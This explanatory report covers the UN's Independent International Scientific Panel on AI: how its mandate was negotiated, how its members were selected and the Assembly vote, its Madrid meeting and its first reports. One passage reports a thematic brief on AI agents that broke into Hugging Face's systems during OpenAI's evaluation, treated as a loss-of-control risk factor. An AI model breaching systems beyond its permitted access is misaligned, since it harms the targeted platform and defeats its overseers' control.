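# The UN scientific panel on AI: the Madrid work plan and the first annual report

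## What the Panel is and where the Madrid meeting fits

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence ("the Panel") is a group of 40 experts who review the research on AI for the United Nations and report on it once a year. The UN General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 and appointed its members to three-year terms in February 2026. They come from all five UN regions and from fields including computer science, law, medicine and journalism. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 to plan their first assessment, which they had less than three months to write.

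The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's job is to inform governments. It "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to its *FAQ*, and its mandate excludes military AI. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they answer for their own scientific judgement and do not represent their governments or employers.

### Who the Panel works for

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, set the Panel's terms in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a four-page text better known as resolution 79/325. The Panel's co-chairs report to the Assembly and hear its views up to twice a year.

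António Guterres, the UN's Secretary-General and chief official, is stepping down after a decade in the post, as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) noted in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. He was responsible for running an open call for candidates and proposing 40 names, which he announced on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations. UN staff serve as the Panel's secretariat. They handle logistics and any other support the members request, but have no say over the findings.

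The Panel presents its work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that the Assembly created in the same resolution. Governments meet there with companies, researchers and civil society groups to compare their approaches to AI. The meeting lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first one in Geneva in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The Dialogue has no regulatory power either. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes it as the political track, to which the Panel adds "a scientific backbone". Every Dialogue must include a presentation of the Panel's annual report, so the meeting schedule sets the Panel's deadlines.

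Developing countries negotiate on these issues mostly through the Group of 77, a bloc named for its 77 original members that now has 134 and usually speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, Uruguay spoke for the group and recalled its long-standing call for the "fair inclusion of developing countries" in AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

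### What it must produce

The resolution requires one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. If several studies find that a common safety test misses dangerous behaviour in the most capable models, the Panel can report this, explain how strong the studies are and point out what nobody has yet measured. Because the report must be non-prescriptive, the Panel cannot tell governments to require a better test.

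Between annual reports, the members may also publish thematic briefs, shorter papers on a single issue. They released the first on 21 September 2026. It covers the AI agents that, while OpenAI was evaluating them, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief.

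Ressa told the Assembly on 19 June 2026 that member states and the Dialogue were "our primary audience", and that the Panel's members also kept the public in mind (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, an automatic transcript). States that cannot assess advanced AI on their own probably have the most to gain. A few governments, including the British, have their own institutes that study it. Most have nothing comparable and rely in negotiations on what companies or better-equipped governments tell them. Giving every member state the same assessment at the same time should narrow that gap, though it cannot supply the engineers a country would need to act on it.

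Sources differ on which document counts as the first annual report. In its FAQ, the Panel promised an "inaugural annual report" for the Geneva Dialogue, and Lennon and Mohamed (2026), writing for UN News in *Putting humans at the centre* shortly before Madrid, also expected the "first report" there. The Panel titled the document it released on 1 July a preliminary report. Bengio had told the Assembly in June that this document could not be comprehensive in the time available and that the first annual report would follow in 2027. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, however, gives May 2027 as the date of the "next annual report", which implies that the July document was already an annual report. Bengio's account is clearer and fits what the members had time to do.

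### A review of existing research

In the Assembly's wording, a scientific assessment involves "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The mandate does not call for new experiments. Reviewers collect studies, judge how well each one supports its conclusion, and report where the studies agree, where they conflict and which questions remain open. Most of the value comes from judging the studies. An adviser who wants to know how AI is affecting employment can find studies that point in several directions, and she can learn from a good assessment which of them deserve more weight and why.

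The method has a weakness when applied to AI: studies take time to run and publish, and companies replace their models every few months, so even a careful review may describe systems that few people still use. But governments that wait for clear proof may get it only after the chance to act has passed, as the Panel acknowledges on its preliminary report page.

The best-known body that works this way is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment bodies set up in 1988 to assess climate science for governments. Comparing it with the AI Panel is useful mainly for showing how the two differ. Oweke describes several differences in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He represented the developing countries' bloc in UN negotiations on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

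In the IPCC, governments help to define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists weigh the evidence and write the reports. A plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure. An assessment cycle takes six to seven years. Under Resolution 79/325, by contrast, governments have no part in reviewing or approving the AI Panel's text, the Panel's members write their own working rules, and a report is due every year.

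A government that has approved an IPCC summary line by line will find it hard to disown later, but Oweke notes that approval has become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised. The AI Panel avoids that bargaining and can publish while its findings are still current. But it gives up the long rounds of review that catch mistakes, and a government that dislikes a finding can reply that it never agreed to it. Oweke argues that the Panel will instead have to earn its standing through open working procedures and rigorous methods for choosing evidence and reviewing drafts.

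The International AI Safety Report, an assessment of AI that Bengio also chairs, predates the Panel. It grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) came out in February 2026, the month the Assembly appointed the Panel. More than 30 people wrote it. Advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations commented on a draft, as did AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It too is a synthesis of existing research, and it makes no specific policy recommendations.

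The Safety Report has a much narrower scope than the Panel. It deals with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and the 2026 edition concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of their capabilities, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope partly so that the report would complement the UN's work. The Panel has to cover benefits as well as risks, and its preliminary report covers health, education, the economy, human rights and culture. Bengio has final responsibility for the Safety Report's content as its chair, while on the Panel he is one of 40 members.

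The Panel is the first scientific body on AI that the whole UN membership set up, and its members come from a wider range of countries and disciplines than AI safety research usually draws on. The UN often calls it "the first global scientific body" on AI, which is true only in a fairly narrow sense. International teams of scientists were already assessing AI for governments before the Panel began, including in the Safety Report.

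### Two confusions over dates

The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. Coverage of the Panel often confuses the two decisions. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) treated the February vote as approval of the Panel itself and credited Guterres with establishing it. IE University, which hosted some of the members for a working dinner during the Madrid meeting, also dated the Panel's creation to February.

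The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus almost six months before it voted on the Panel's members in February. The United States voted against the appointments, and its representative objected to the establishment of the Panel "as currently constituted". Anyone who mistakes the February vote for the founding vote will therefore wrongly conclude that the Assembly created the Panel over American opposition.

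The Panel first met online on 3 March, when its members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. The gathering that opened in the Spanish parliament in Madrid on 22 April was its "first in-person meeting", as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in a photograph caption on its home page. La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026), from the office of Spain's prime minister, instead calls Madrid the Panel's "first meeting", as does the full title of Sánchez's *Speech by the President of the Government of Spain* (2026). The UN's introduction to the remarks by Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the March meeting as a "virtual first meeting", although a photograph of him attending in New York could suggest that everyone had travelled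 there.

The Madrid meeting mattered so much because the Panel had little time. In March Guterres had given the members "a few months" to agree on working methods, choose priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment. The meeting opened on day 69 of the 139 days between their appointment and the release of the preliminary report. Until then, the 40 members, who had never worked together as a group, had met only online. Bengio told the Assembly in June that the crucial discussions on the report's structure and scope took place in Madrid, as did those that led to a small editorial group with volunteers from every working group.

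The dates below begin with the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital technology in which governments first committed to creating the Panel.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2024 | The General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact |
| 26 August 2025 | The Assembly creates the Panel and the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325 |
| 25 September to 31 October 2025 | The open call for Panel members draws more than 2,600 applications |
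| 4 February 2026 | Guterres announces his list of 40 candidates |
| 12 February 2026 | The Assembly appoints all 40 for three years |
| 3 March 2026 | The Panel meets for the first time, online, and elects its co-chairs |
| 22 April 2026 | The Panel's first in-person meeting opens in Madrid |
| 1 July 2026 | The Panel releases its preliminary report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The first Global Dialogue takes place in Geneva |
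| 21 September 2026 | The Panel releases its first thematic brief |
| 3–4 May 2027 | The second Global Dialogue meets in New York, with the first full annual report due |

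## 2023 to August 2025: how governments agreed the mandate

The idea for the Panel came from the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary group of experts that Guterres convened in 2023 to examine how countries could cooperate on governing AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue. According to the United Nations, Guterres later told the Panel's members that the Advisory Body's work had been "policy-oriented" and that theirs was scientific.

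Governments took up both proposals in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Compact left the Panel's terms of reference to a separate negotiation. Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, chaired the talks and wrote the drafts as "co-facilitators".

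The talks took eight months. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who had led the Advisory Body's research, called them "arduous" in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. Governments first met on 17 January 2025, went through the first full draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, and received four revisions by 17 July, according to the timeline on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page.

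### What the first drafts proposed

On 28 February the co-facilitators issued a summary of what they had heard so far, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It would have given the Panel a wider role than it has now. Besides assessing research, members would have looked ahead to where AI was going, offered "early warnings" about fast-moving technologies, and started "targeted research on capacity-building gaps", meaning the skills and resources countries lack. A selection committee would have overseen an open nomination process.

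The co-facilitators followed this on 19 March with a "zero draft", the first full text of a resolution. It split the Panel into an Expert Committee of 20 and an Advisory Committee of 40. The Secretary-General would appoint the Expert Committee, which would define the research areas, set up working groups, choose their chairs and oversee everything the Panel published. The Advisory Committee would contribute to that work. The General Assembly would elect its members, with the seats divided equally among the UN's five regions. Members of both committees would serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of governments.

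| | Elements paper, February | Zero draft, March | Resolution 79/325, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | One body of independent experts | Expert Committee of 20, Advisory Committee of 40 | One body of 40 experts |
| Selection | Open nominations under a selection committee | Secretary-General appoints the 20, Assembly elects the 40 | Secretary-General recommends 40 names after an open call, Assembly appoints them |
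| Early warning | Horizon scanning and early warnings | "Timely and adaptive outputs" | No mention |
| New research | Targeted research on capacity-building gaps | "Undertaking analysis" and identifying capacity gaps and model biases | Existing research only |
| Length of terms | Not set | Three years, renewable once; two years for the first Expert Committee | Three years, with no mention of renewal |

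Participants disagreed early about whether the Panel should do new research. In a statement of 19 February, the Group of 77 (2025) wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was missing, particularly about developing countries. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), a business lobby, asked in its comments on the zero draft for the text to state clearly that the Panel "does not conduct new research". It also proposed deleting the words "model biases".

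The adopted text is much closer to what the business lobby wanted, although the drafts don't show that its comments caused the change. The panel's members can report that nobody has studied a question, such as how AI affects farm work in West Africa, but they have no mandate to commission the research.

The zero draft dropped the early-warning task, and the adopted text does not include it either. Even so, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes itself in its FAQ as a "global early-warning system". Its members can warn governments about a new danger if existing research supports the warning, but they have no duty to watch for new dangers.

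### How much say governments should have

The hardest question was whether governments should have any way to influence the Panel's work. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance. Richer countries, he writes, "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

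The bloc's early position went much further than a tenuous link. On 14 March the Group of 77 (2025) proposed that government representatives form a plenary, that member states elect the Panel's leadership (its bureau), and that independent scientists staff the working groups. Its delegate said the bloc "strongly rejects" a selection committee because governments would elect the bureau themselves. Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc, may be describing its final position.

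It argued that the Panel needed political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility, because a government that has had no part in an assessment has less reason to act on it. The opposing argument was that a government that can influence who writes a report, or how they work, can use that influence to soften findings that embarrass it. The European Union said at the adoption that the Panel's scientific independence had been one of its priorities from the start.

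The first revision of the draft, on 15 May, came closest to what the developing countries had asked for. It would have created a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input, according to CADE's summary, *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). CADE is a project that follows digital policy for civil society groups. A separate committee of 20 would have appointed the Panel's members. The Plenary would have elected ten of the committee's members from member states' nominees, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten.

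The second revision, of 4 June, left out both bodies. The Secretary-General would now run an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 people to the Assembly, giving "due consideration" to nominations from member states and others. In their covering letter (United Nations, 2025), the co-facilitators said the draft included "bridging proposals" on points where governments disagreed.

The new draft satisfied neither the developing countries nor the campaigners. The digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital reported in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the Group of 77 had said it could not support the text. The organisation itself called the draft "a clear regression" and complained that appointments had become more state-centric. This criticism is only partly right. The draft abolished a committee that was meant to be independent, but governments would have nominated half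 its members, and now they could only vote on a list drawn up by someone else.

From then on, the argument over appointments was about a few words. The third revision, on 24 June, kept the "due consideration" for governments' nominations and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. The fourth, on 17 July, dropped the reference to nominations and applied the cap to people with the same affiliation, such as an employer. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) called it the "final draft" and placed it under a silence procedure, meaning the text would stand unless a delegation objected before one o'clock the next afternoon.

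Some delegations probably did object, because the UN General Assembly adopted a different text in August. It again promises due consideration to nominations from member states, but this time does not mention anyone else's, and the cap covers both nationality and affiliation. Governments can therefore put forward names, vote on the list and question the co-chairs, but they cannot instruct the panel's members or change what they write.

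### The Oxford proposal

An outside proposal from April 2025 would have given governments much more control without requiring unanimity. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a council of 40 member states, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms. (AIGI is the AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford.) A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would sit beneath the council, along with four working groups on fixed subjects.

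The experts would write the annual report, and any state on the council could then add a footnote recording its dissent. The council would need a two-thirds majority to change the wording, or to approve the report if consensus failed. Morse and colleagues expected governments to publicise and use a report they had approved, and expected voting to be quicker than the consensus the IPCC relies on. They pointed to the UN agencies for civil aviation and nuclear energy, which have governing boards of 36 and 35 states.

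With all 40 states voting, 27 could rewrite a finding and 14 could block the whole report. The Group of 77 has 134 of the UN's 193 members, so it would hold about 28 seats if the council's seats were allocated in proportion to UN membership. That would be just enough to amend the text alone if it voted as a bloc. Its share might have been smaller, since Morse and colleagues wanted the leading AI countries on the council.

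Their precedents also fit appointing experts better than approving findings. The nuclear agency's board approves updates to safety standards, which are decisions about how much risk to accept, and governments can reasonably vote on those. But 27 governments cannot settle whether the evidence shows that AI is reducing employment by agreeing on an answer. The General Assembly did not create such a council.

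### Adoption without a vote

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote, but some speakers expressed reservations afterwards, according to an automatic transcript of the speeches, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025). Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said that the process had been "tougher than expected" and that the EU was "not entirely satisfied" with the result. The Group of 77 (2025), speaking for developing countries, warned others not to mistake its flexibility for a willingness to give up its core priorities. The points it had pressed included a meaningful part in nominations.

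Britain used its speech to limit what the developing countries had won. Its delegate said the cap of two members per nationality was meant to keep the geographical balance and did not create "country slots" or give any delegation a role in designating members. Russia stressed that the Panel must deal only with non-military matters.

Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution, which lets a state record its disagreement without forcing a vote. The United States dissociated itself only from the references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. It called the Panel a "non-binding" scientific process and rejected efforts by global bodies to exert "undue influence" over AI governance. It did not oppose the Panel's creation, but six months later it voted against appointing its members.

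### The terms of resolution 79/325

The resolution has twelve numbered paragraphs. The first three set up the Panel, the next five set up the Global Dialogue, and the remaining four cover both.

#### Reports and briefs

The Panel must present its assessments in one summary report a year, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". The word "including" could mean that the briefs are chapters of the annual report, but the elements paper had listed "specialized briefs" as a separate product, and the Panel reads the final text the same way. Governments set no number, length or timetable for the briefs, although the Group of 77 had wanted thematic digests every quarter.

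Oweke writes that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. If so, that is the Panel's choice, because the resolution sets the same principles for all of the Panel's assessments: independence, scientific credibility and rigour, multidisciplinarity and inclusive participation.

The Panel must present the annual report at the Global Dialogue. The elements paper would also have required the Panel to publish its reports before the Dialogue, but the Group of 77 thought it too early to be so specific, and the adopted text does not include the requirement. The Panel could therefore publish the report on the morning of the meeting, which would leave delegations little time to read it.

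#### Subject matter

The reports cover the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. The final list omits capabilities, which were in the zero draft, and assessments of AI governance and its gaps, which the Group of 77 had requested. Omitting capabilities makes little practical difference, since nobody can assess a system's risks without describing what it can do. The omission of governance matters more, because assessing gaps in regulation comes close to advising governments how to fill them.

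The co-facilitators added the rule against prescribing policy late, in June. The May draft had called only for a "policy-relevant" report, and the June revision added "non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The resolution does not define "non-prescriptive", so the panel's members had to work out how close they could come to making a recommendation.

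The resolution excludes military AI in its preamble, not in its numbered paragraphs. The exclusion became stricter from draft to draft. In early June the preamble only described the Global Digital Compact as covering the non-military domain. In the 24 June version, which is on the UN General Assembly's website, the resolution itself focused on non-military AI. By 17 July the co-facilitators had extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue.

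Global Partners Digital had objected in June that such a limit could exclude "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help a hospital protect its records or an army attack a power grid. The final resolution does not mention dual-use systems or give guidance on how much the Panel may discuss these uses.

#### Members and officers

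Members serve for three years. The zero draft would have allowed them a second term and limited the first Expert Committee to two years, so that the whole Panel would not change at once. Governments dropped both ideas, so all 40 terms end together in February 2029. The resolution does not make clear whether anyone may stay on.

The Secretary-General must choose candidates for their expertise in AI and related fields, balance regions and the numbers of women and men, and take into account countries at different levels of technological development. UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The June draft had only encouraged this. Such an interest does not disqualify anyone, so an employee of an AI company can serve. The Oxford proposal would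 have barred such employees from its main committee.

The members elect two co-chairs from among themselves, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. The zero draft proposed that the Secretary-General appoint the chairs, and the Group of 77 proposed that governments elect them. The resolution gives these officers only one specific task, meeting the General Assembly.

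#### Working groups and the Assembly

The Panel may set up working groups "as needed" and "consult informally with external experts". It decides how many groups to have and what they cover. The resolution does not say whether outsiders can join a group or help to write its text. When the resolution was adopted, Britain said it hoped the working groups would "draw in specialist knowledge", which suggests that it expected the resolution to be interpreted broadly.

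The proposed Plenary on AI was reduced to meetings between the co-chairs and the Assembly, with a maximum of two a year and no minimum. Delegates can criticise the work or suggest subjects, but the panel's members do not have to follow their suggestions.

#### Staff, money and review

Governments asked the Secretary-General to provide a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates" by drawing on the whole UN system. The zero draft had named three bodies to supply it: the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the cultural and educational agency. All three names were removed in June. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for mandates and donors' money, and that governments did not want to put the digital office in charge. According to the Panel's FAQ, the digital office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff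 from the ITU and UNESCO.

There was very little money for the Panel. Just before the adoption, a UN official told the Assembly that the costs he could estimate were $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year after that. These figures excluded travel for the Panel's members, which the UN assumed donors would pay for. The resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute and requires their contributions to be public. It provides no other safeguard if an AI company wants to help fund a body that assesses its products.

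The resolution has no expiry date. The Assembly "may" decide whether the Panel's terms continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027. The Group of 77 had argued against a high-level review of the Panel, and the June draft had said that the Panel "shall be reviewed". Governments could still change or end the mandate with more than a year left in the members' terms.

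The paragraphs on the Dialogue also require the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance, in time to feed into the same review. The July draft had called for a negotiated declaration, and the United States objected even to the weaker "common understandings". If the consultations go ahead as planned, the Panel's first full annual report will arrive while they are under way.

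### What the governments left open

The resolution contains no rules of procedure. It does not specify whether the Panel decides by vote or by consensus, what happens when a member disagrees with a finding, who reviews the drafts or how members choose their evidence. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest, but the resolution assigns nobody to check the disclosures and sets no test for when a conflict should keep a member out of a discussion. It also has no procedure for replacing a member who resigns.

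Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". The drafts support him. CADE found that the second revision, which removed the Plenary on AI, had fewer details about both the Panel and the Dialogue than earlier versions. In the IPCC, a plenary of governments writes the rules. After the co-facilitators removed the plenary, governments could have set the Panel's rules only by negotiating them line by line in the resolution, which would probably have reopened the dispute over their influence.

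It is not certain who should write the rules. Oweke assigns the job to the co-chairs and vice-chairs, but the resolution does not give them that power. The UN official who presented the costs said that "the panel" would determine its format, scope and modalities, which suggests that all 40 members would decide together. He could not estimate the cost of their meetings without those decisions, and Britain complained that governments were approving a body without knowing what it would cost.

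Because of the gap, the Panel's members had to agree on how to work while they were already writing, and governments were unsure what safeguards existed. In June 2026, ten months after the adoption, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) used its *EU Statement* to ask the co-chairs what mechanisms they used "in practice" to manage conflicts of interest, given how many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes.

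## September 2025 to March 2026: choosing the members and co-chairs

Guterres opened the search for members on 25 September 2025, a month after the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325. Anyone except a UN employee could apply until 31 October by filling in an online form and emailing a CV of up to three pages, in English. The post is unpaid, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, so members earn their income elsewhere, some of them at AI companies.

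The UN wanted people who study or build AI, including safety specialists, and people who apply it in areas such as health, agriculture and transport. It also invited experts on AI governance and on AI's effects on society, the economy and the environment. It received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, about 65 for each seat.

### How the UN picked 40 names

Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres called the review "independent" in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Governments did not run it, but the digital office is part of Guterres's own administration, and the same three bodies now staff the Panel's secretariat.

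The UN first assessed candidates' expertise in AI and related fields, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN then chose 40 of them, considering the mix of disciplines, regions, women and men, and richer and poorer countries. It also had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations, but it has not explained how much they counted. Ukraine's delegate later referred to the Russian member as Russia's nominee, so at least one government's nominee was chosen.

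Guterres announced the list on 4 February 2026 with Amandeep Gill, his technology envoy. Lennon (2026), in *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*, pointed out that geopolitical tensions and differing attitudes to regulation could make it hard for such a mixed group to agree. Gill replied to such doubts by recalling that scientists from rival countries had worked together during the Cold War.

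Governments had eight days to study the names before they voted on the list as a whole. A government that objected to one person had to either accept that person or withhold support from the other 39.

### The vote on 12 February

The Assembly appointed the members at a 41-minute meeting on the afternoon of 12 February. The meeting's official record is A/80/PV.72, and the list Guterres submitted is A/80/619, according to the United Nations' video archive entry *Assemblée générale : 72e séance plénière, 80e session* (2026).

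The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments to the Panel, which was 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 member states did not take part. The Assembly often makes appointments without a vote, as it did earlier in the same meeting for two members of a UN inspection body, one of them an American.

| Country | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The UN has no business governing AI, and the selection was not transparent |
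| Paraguay | Against | None reported |
| Ukraine | Abstained | The Russian member's ties to Russian institutions |
| Tunisia | Abstained | None reported |

The Associated Press reported that Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Paraguay and Tunisia belong to the Group of 77, which supported the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

Ukraine objected to Andrei Neznamov, who works on AI governance at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and chairs Russia's AI ethics commission. According to the United Nations, Ukraine's delegate said that Neznamov was involved in managing a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. His job as the bank's managing director for "human-centric AI" is narrower than that suggests, but the concern is fair because Sberbank develops its own AI models and the Russian state controls the bank. Ukraine still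 backed the Panel and joined a European Union statement welcoming it.

Other members besides Neznamov also have links to governments. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Members serve in a personal capacity, but governments don't always treat them that way. Spain's Ministerio para la Transformación Digital announced the appointment of the Spanish physicist Román Orús in *El español Román Orús, designado por Naciones Unidas miembro del Panel Científico* (2026), and presented it as strengthening Spain's leadership in AI governance.

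Several delegations told the new members at the meeting what they wanted. Britain urged them to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. China asked them to make capacity-building a "core issue". The Group of 77 said the Panel would assess the risks, opportunities and "governance" of AI, although governments had left governance out of the mandate six months earlier. Spain offered to host the first in-person meeting.

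### The American objection

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should return to its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and stop trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine which countries are strongest. She said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

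Lovelace also said the United States was concerned about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel. The United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and preferred to work with "like-minded nations".

Most of this was already American policy. At a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, the day before the call for candidates opened, the United States opposed every multilateral effort to govern AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. That autumn the United States also told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI by international bodies.

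The argument about authority is weak when applied to the Panel, whose members cannot make rules. The United States itself had called the Panel "non-binding" in August. No country gave up any authority by appointing 40 people to review research, though a government can reasonably worry that an influential assessment will lead to rules later.

The complaint about transparency is stronger. The UN published the selection criteria, the number of applications and the names of the reviewing bodies. In its public explanations, it did not identify the individual reviewers or say how they scored candidates or weighed a strong CV against the need for regional balance. It had good reason to keep unsuccessful applicants' names private, but it could have explained the scoring without naming anyone.

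The worry about authoritarian governments is harder to judge. Two members are Chinese, one is Russian and one is Iranian. The Iranian, Hoda Heidari, works at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, so her nationality is a poor guide to who she might answer to. Neznamov and Jian Wang, however, have employers that their governments can put pressure on. Wang founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research institute in China. But he and Neznamov are only two of the 40 members, and they need to persuade colleagues from many other countries.

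Two Americans took seats on the Panel despite the American vote: Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. The preliminary report lists both as members.

### Where the members come from

The Panel has 19 women and 21 men. Ressa told the Assembly in June 2026 that they came from 33 countries, according to an automatic transcript by UN Transcripts, but the United Nations' official list, *Panel Members*, includes 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the resolution allows, and 34 countries have one.

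The figure of 37 is better supported, and IISD (2026) named the same 37 countries when it reported on the nominations. Counting by residence doesn't produce 33 either, because Kherroubi Garcia (2026), who runs a network on responsible AI, found in *Tech Futures* that the members live in 26 countries. Ressa may have misspoken, or the transcription software may have made an error.

The list gives one nationality per person. It lists Ressa as Filipino, but Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026) notes that she is a dual citizen. Her other citizenship is American. If the UN counted both, the Panel would have three Americans, which would exceed the limit. The resolution does not mention dual nationality.

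The resolution requires geographical "balance" but sets no quotas, and the UN's five regional groups have very different numbers of members:

| UN regional group | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| African | 8 | Joyce Nakatumba Nabende (Uganda), who heads the AI centre at Makerere University; Vukosi Marivate (South Africa), a data scientist |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | Balaraman Ravindran (India), who founded a centre for responsible AI; Leslie Teo (Singapore), who leads work on a language model for Southeast Asia |
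| Eastern European | 3 | Aleksandra Korolova (Latvia), who studies AI's effects on society; Piotr Sankowski (Poland), who works on algorithms |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 4 | Teresa Ludermir (Brazil), who works on neural networks; Alvitta Ottley (Saint Kitts and Nevis), who works on data visualisation |
| Western European and others | 15 | Sonia Livingstone (Britain), who studies children's rights online; Bernhard Schölkopf (Germany), who works on machine learning |

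The last group includes Australia, Canada, Israel, Türkiye and, for this purpose, the United States. It contains about 15% of the UN's member states but has 38% of the panel's seats. Group of 77 countries, counting China, have 19 panel members, nine fewer than their share of the UN's membership would give them.

Kherroubi Garcia also counts members by where they live, which shifts the balance further towards rich countries. Nine members live in the United States and four in Britain, and more than half of the Panel lives in Europe or North America. Only three of the eight African members live in Africa. For example, Adji Bousso Dieng, from Senegal, teaches at Princeton, and Rita Orji, from Nigeria, teaches at Dalhousie University in Canada.

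Kherroubi Garcia rightly argues that people who move abroad do not stop being Senegalese or Nigerian, and that their experience of more than one country is useful. Many of them also keep working with institutions at home. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, for example, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But someone who works in Kampala probably knows more about unreliable electricity or a shortage of computing power there than a colleague who left years ago. Many African researchers still have to move abroad to do leading work in AI, a problem that the members' careers reflect and that the Panel should help with.

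### What they know

Most members are computer scientists or engineers. Kherroubi Garcia counted two physicists and one person each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine. He seems to have classified members by training, since his tally omits journalism. The philosopher is Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian who writes on the ethics of AI. One of the physicists, Melahat Bilge Demirköz from Türkiye, uses AI to analyse radiation in space.

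Computer scientists can judge whether a test of an AI model was sound, but they are less qualified to decide which of two conflicting studies on wages is better. The official biographies mention only one economist, Teo, a former chief economist of GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund.

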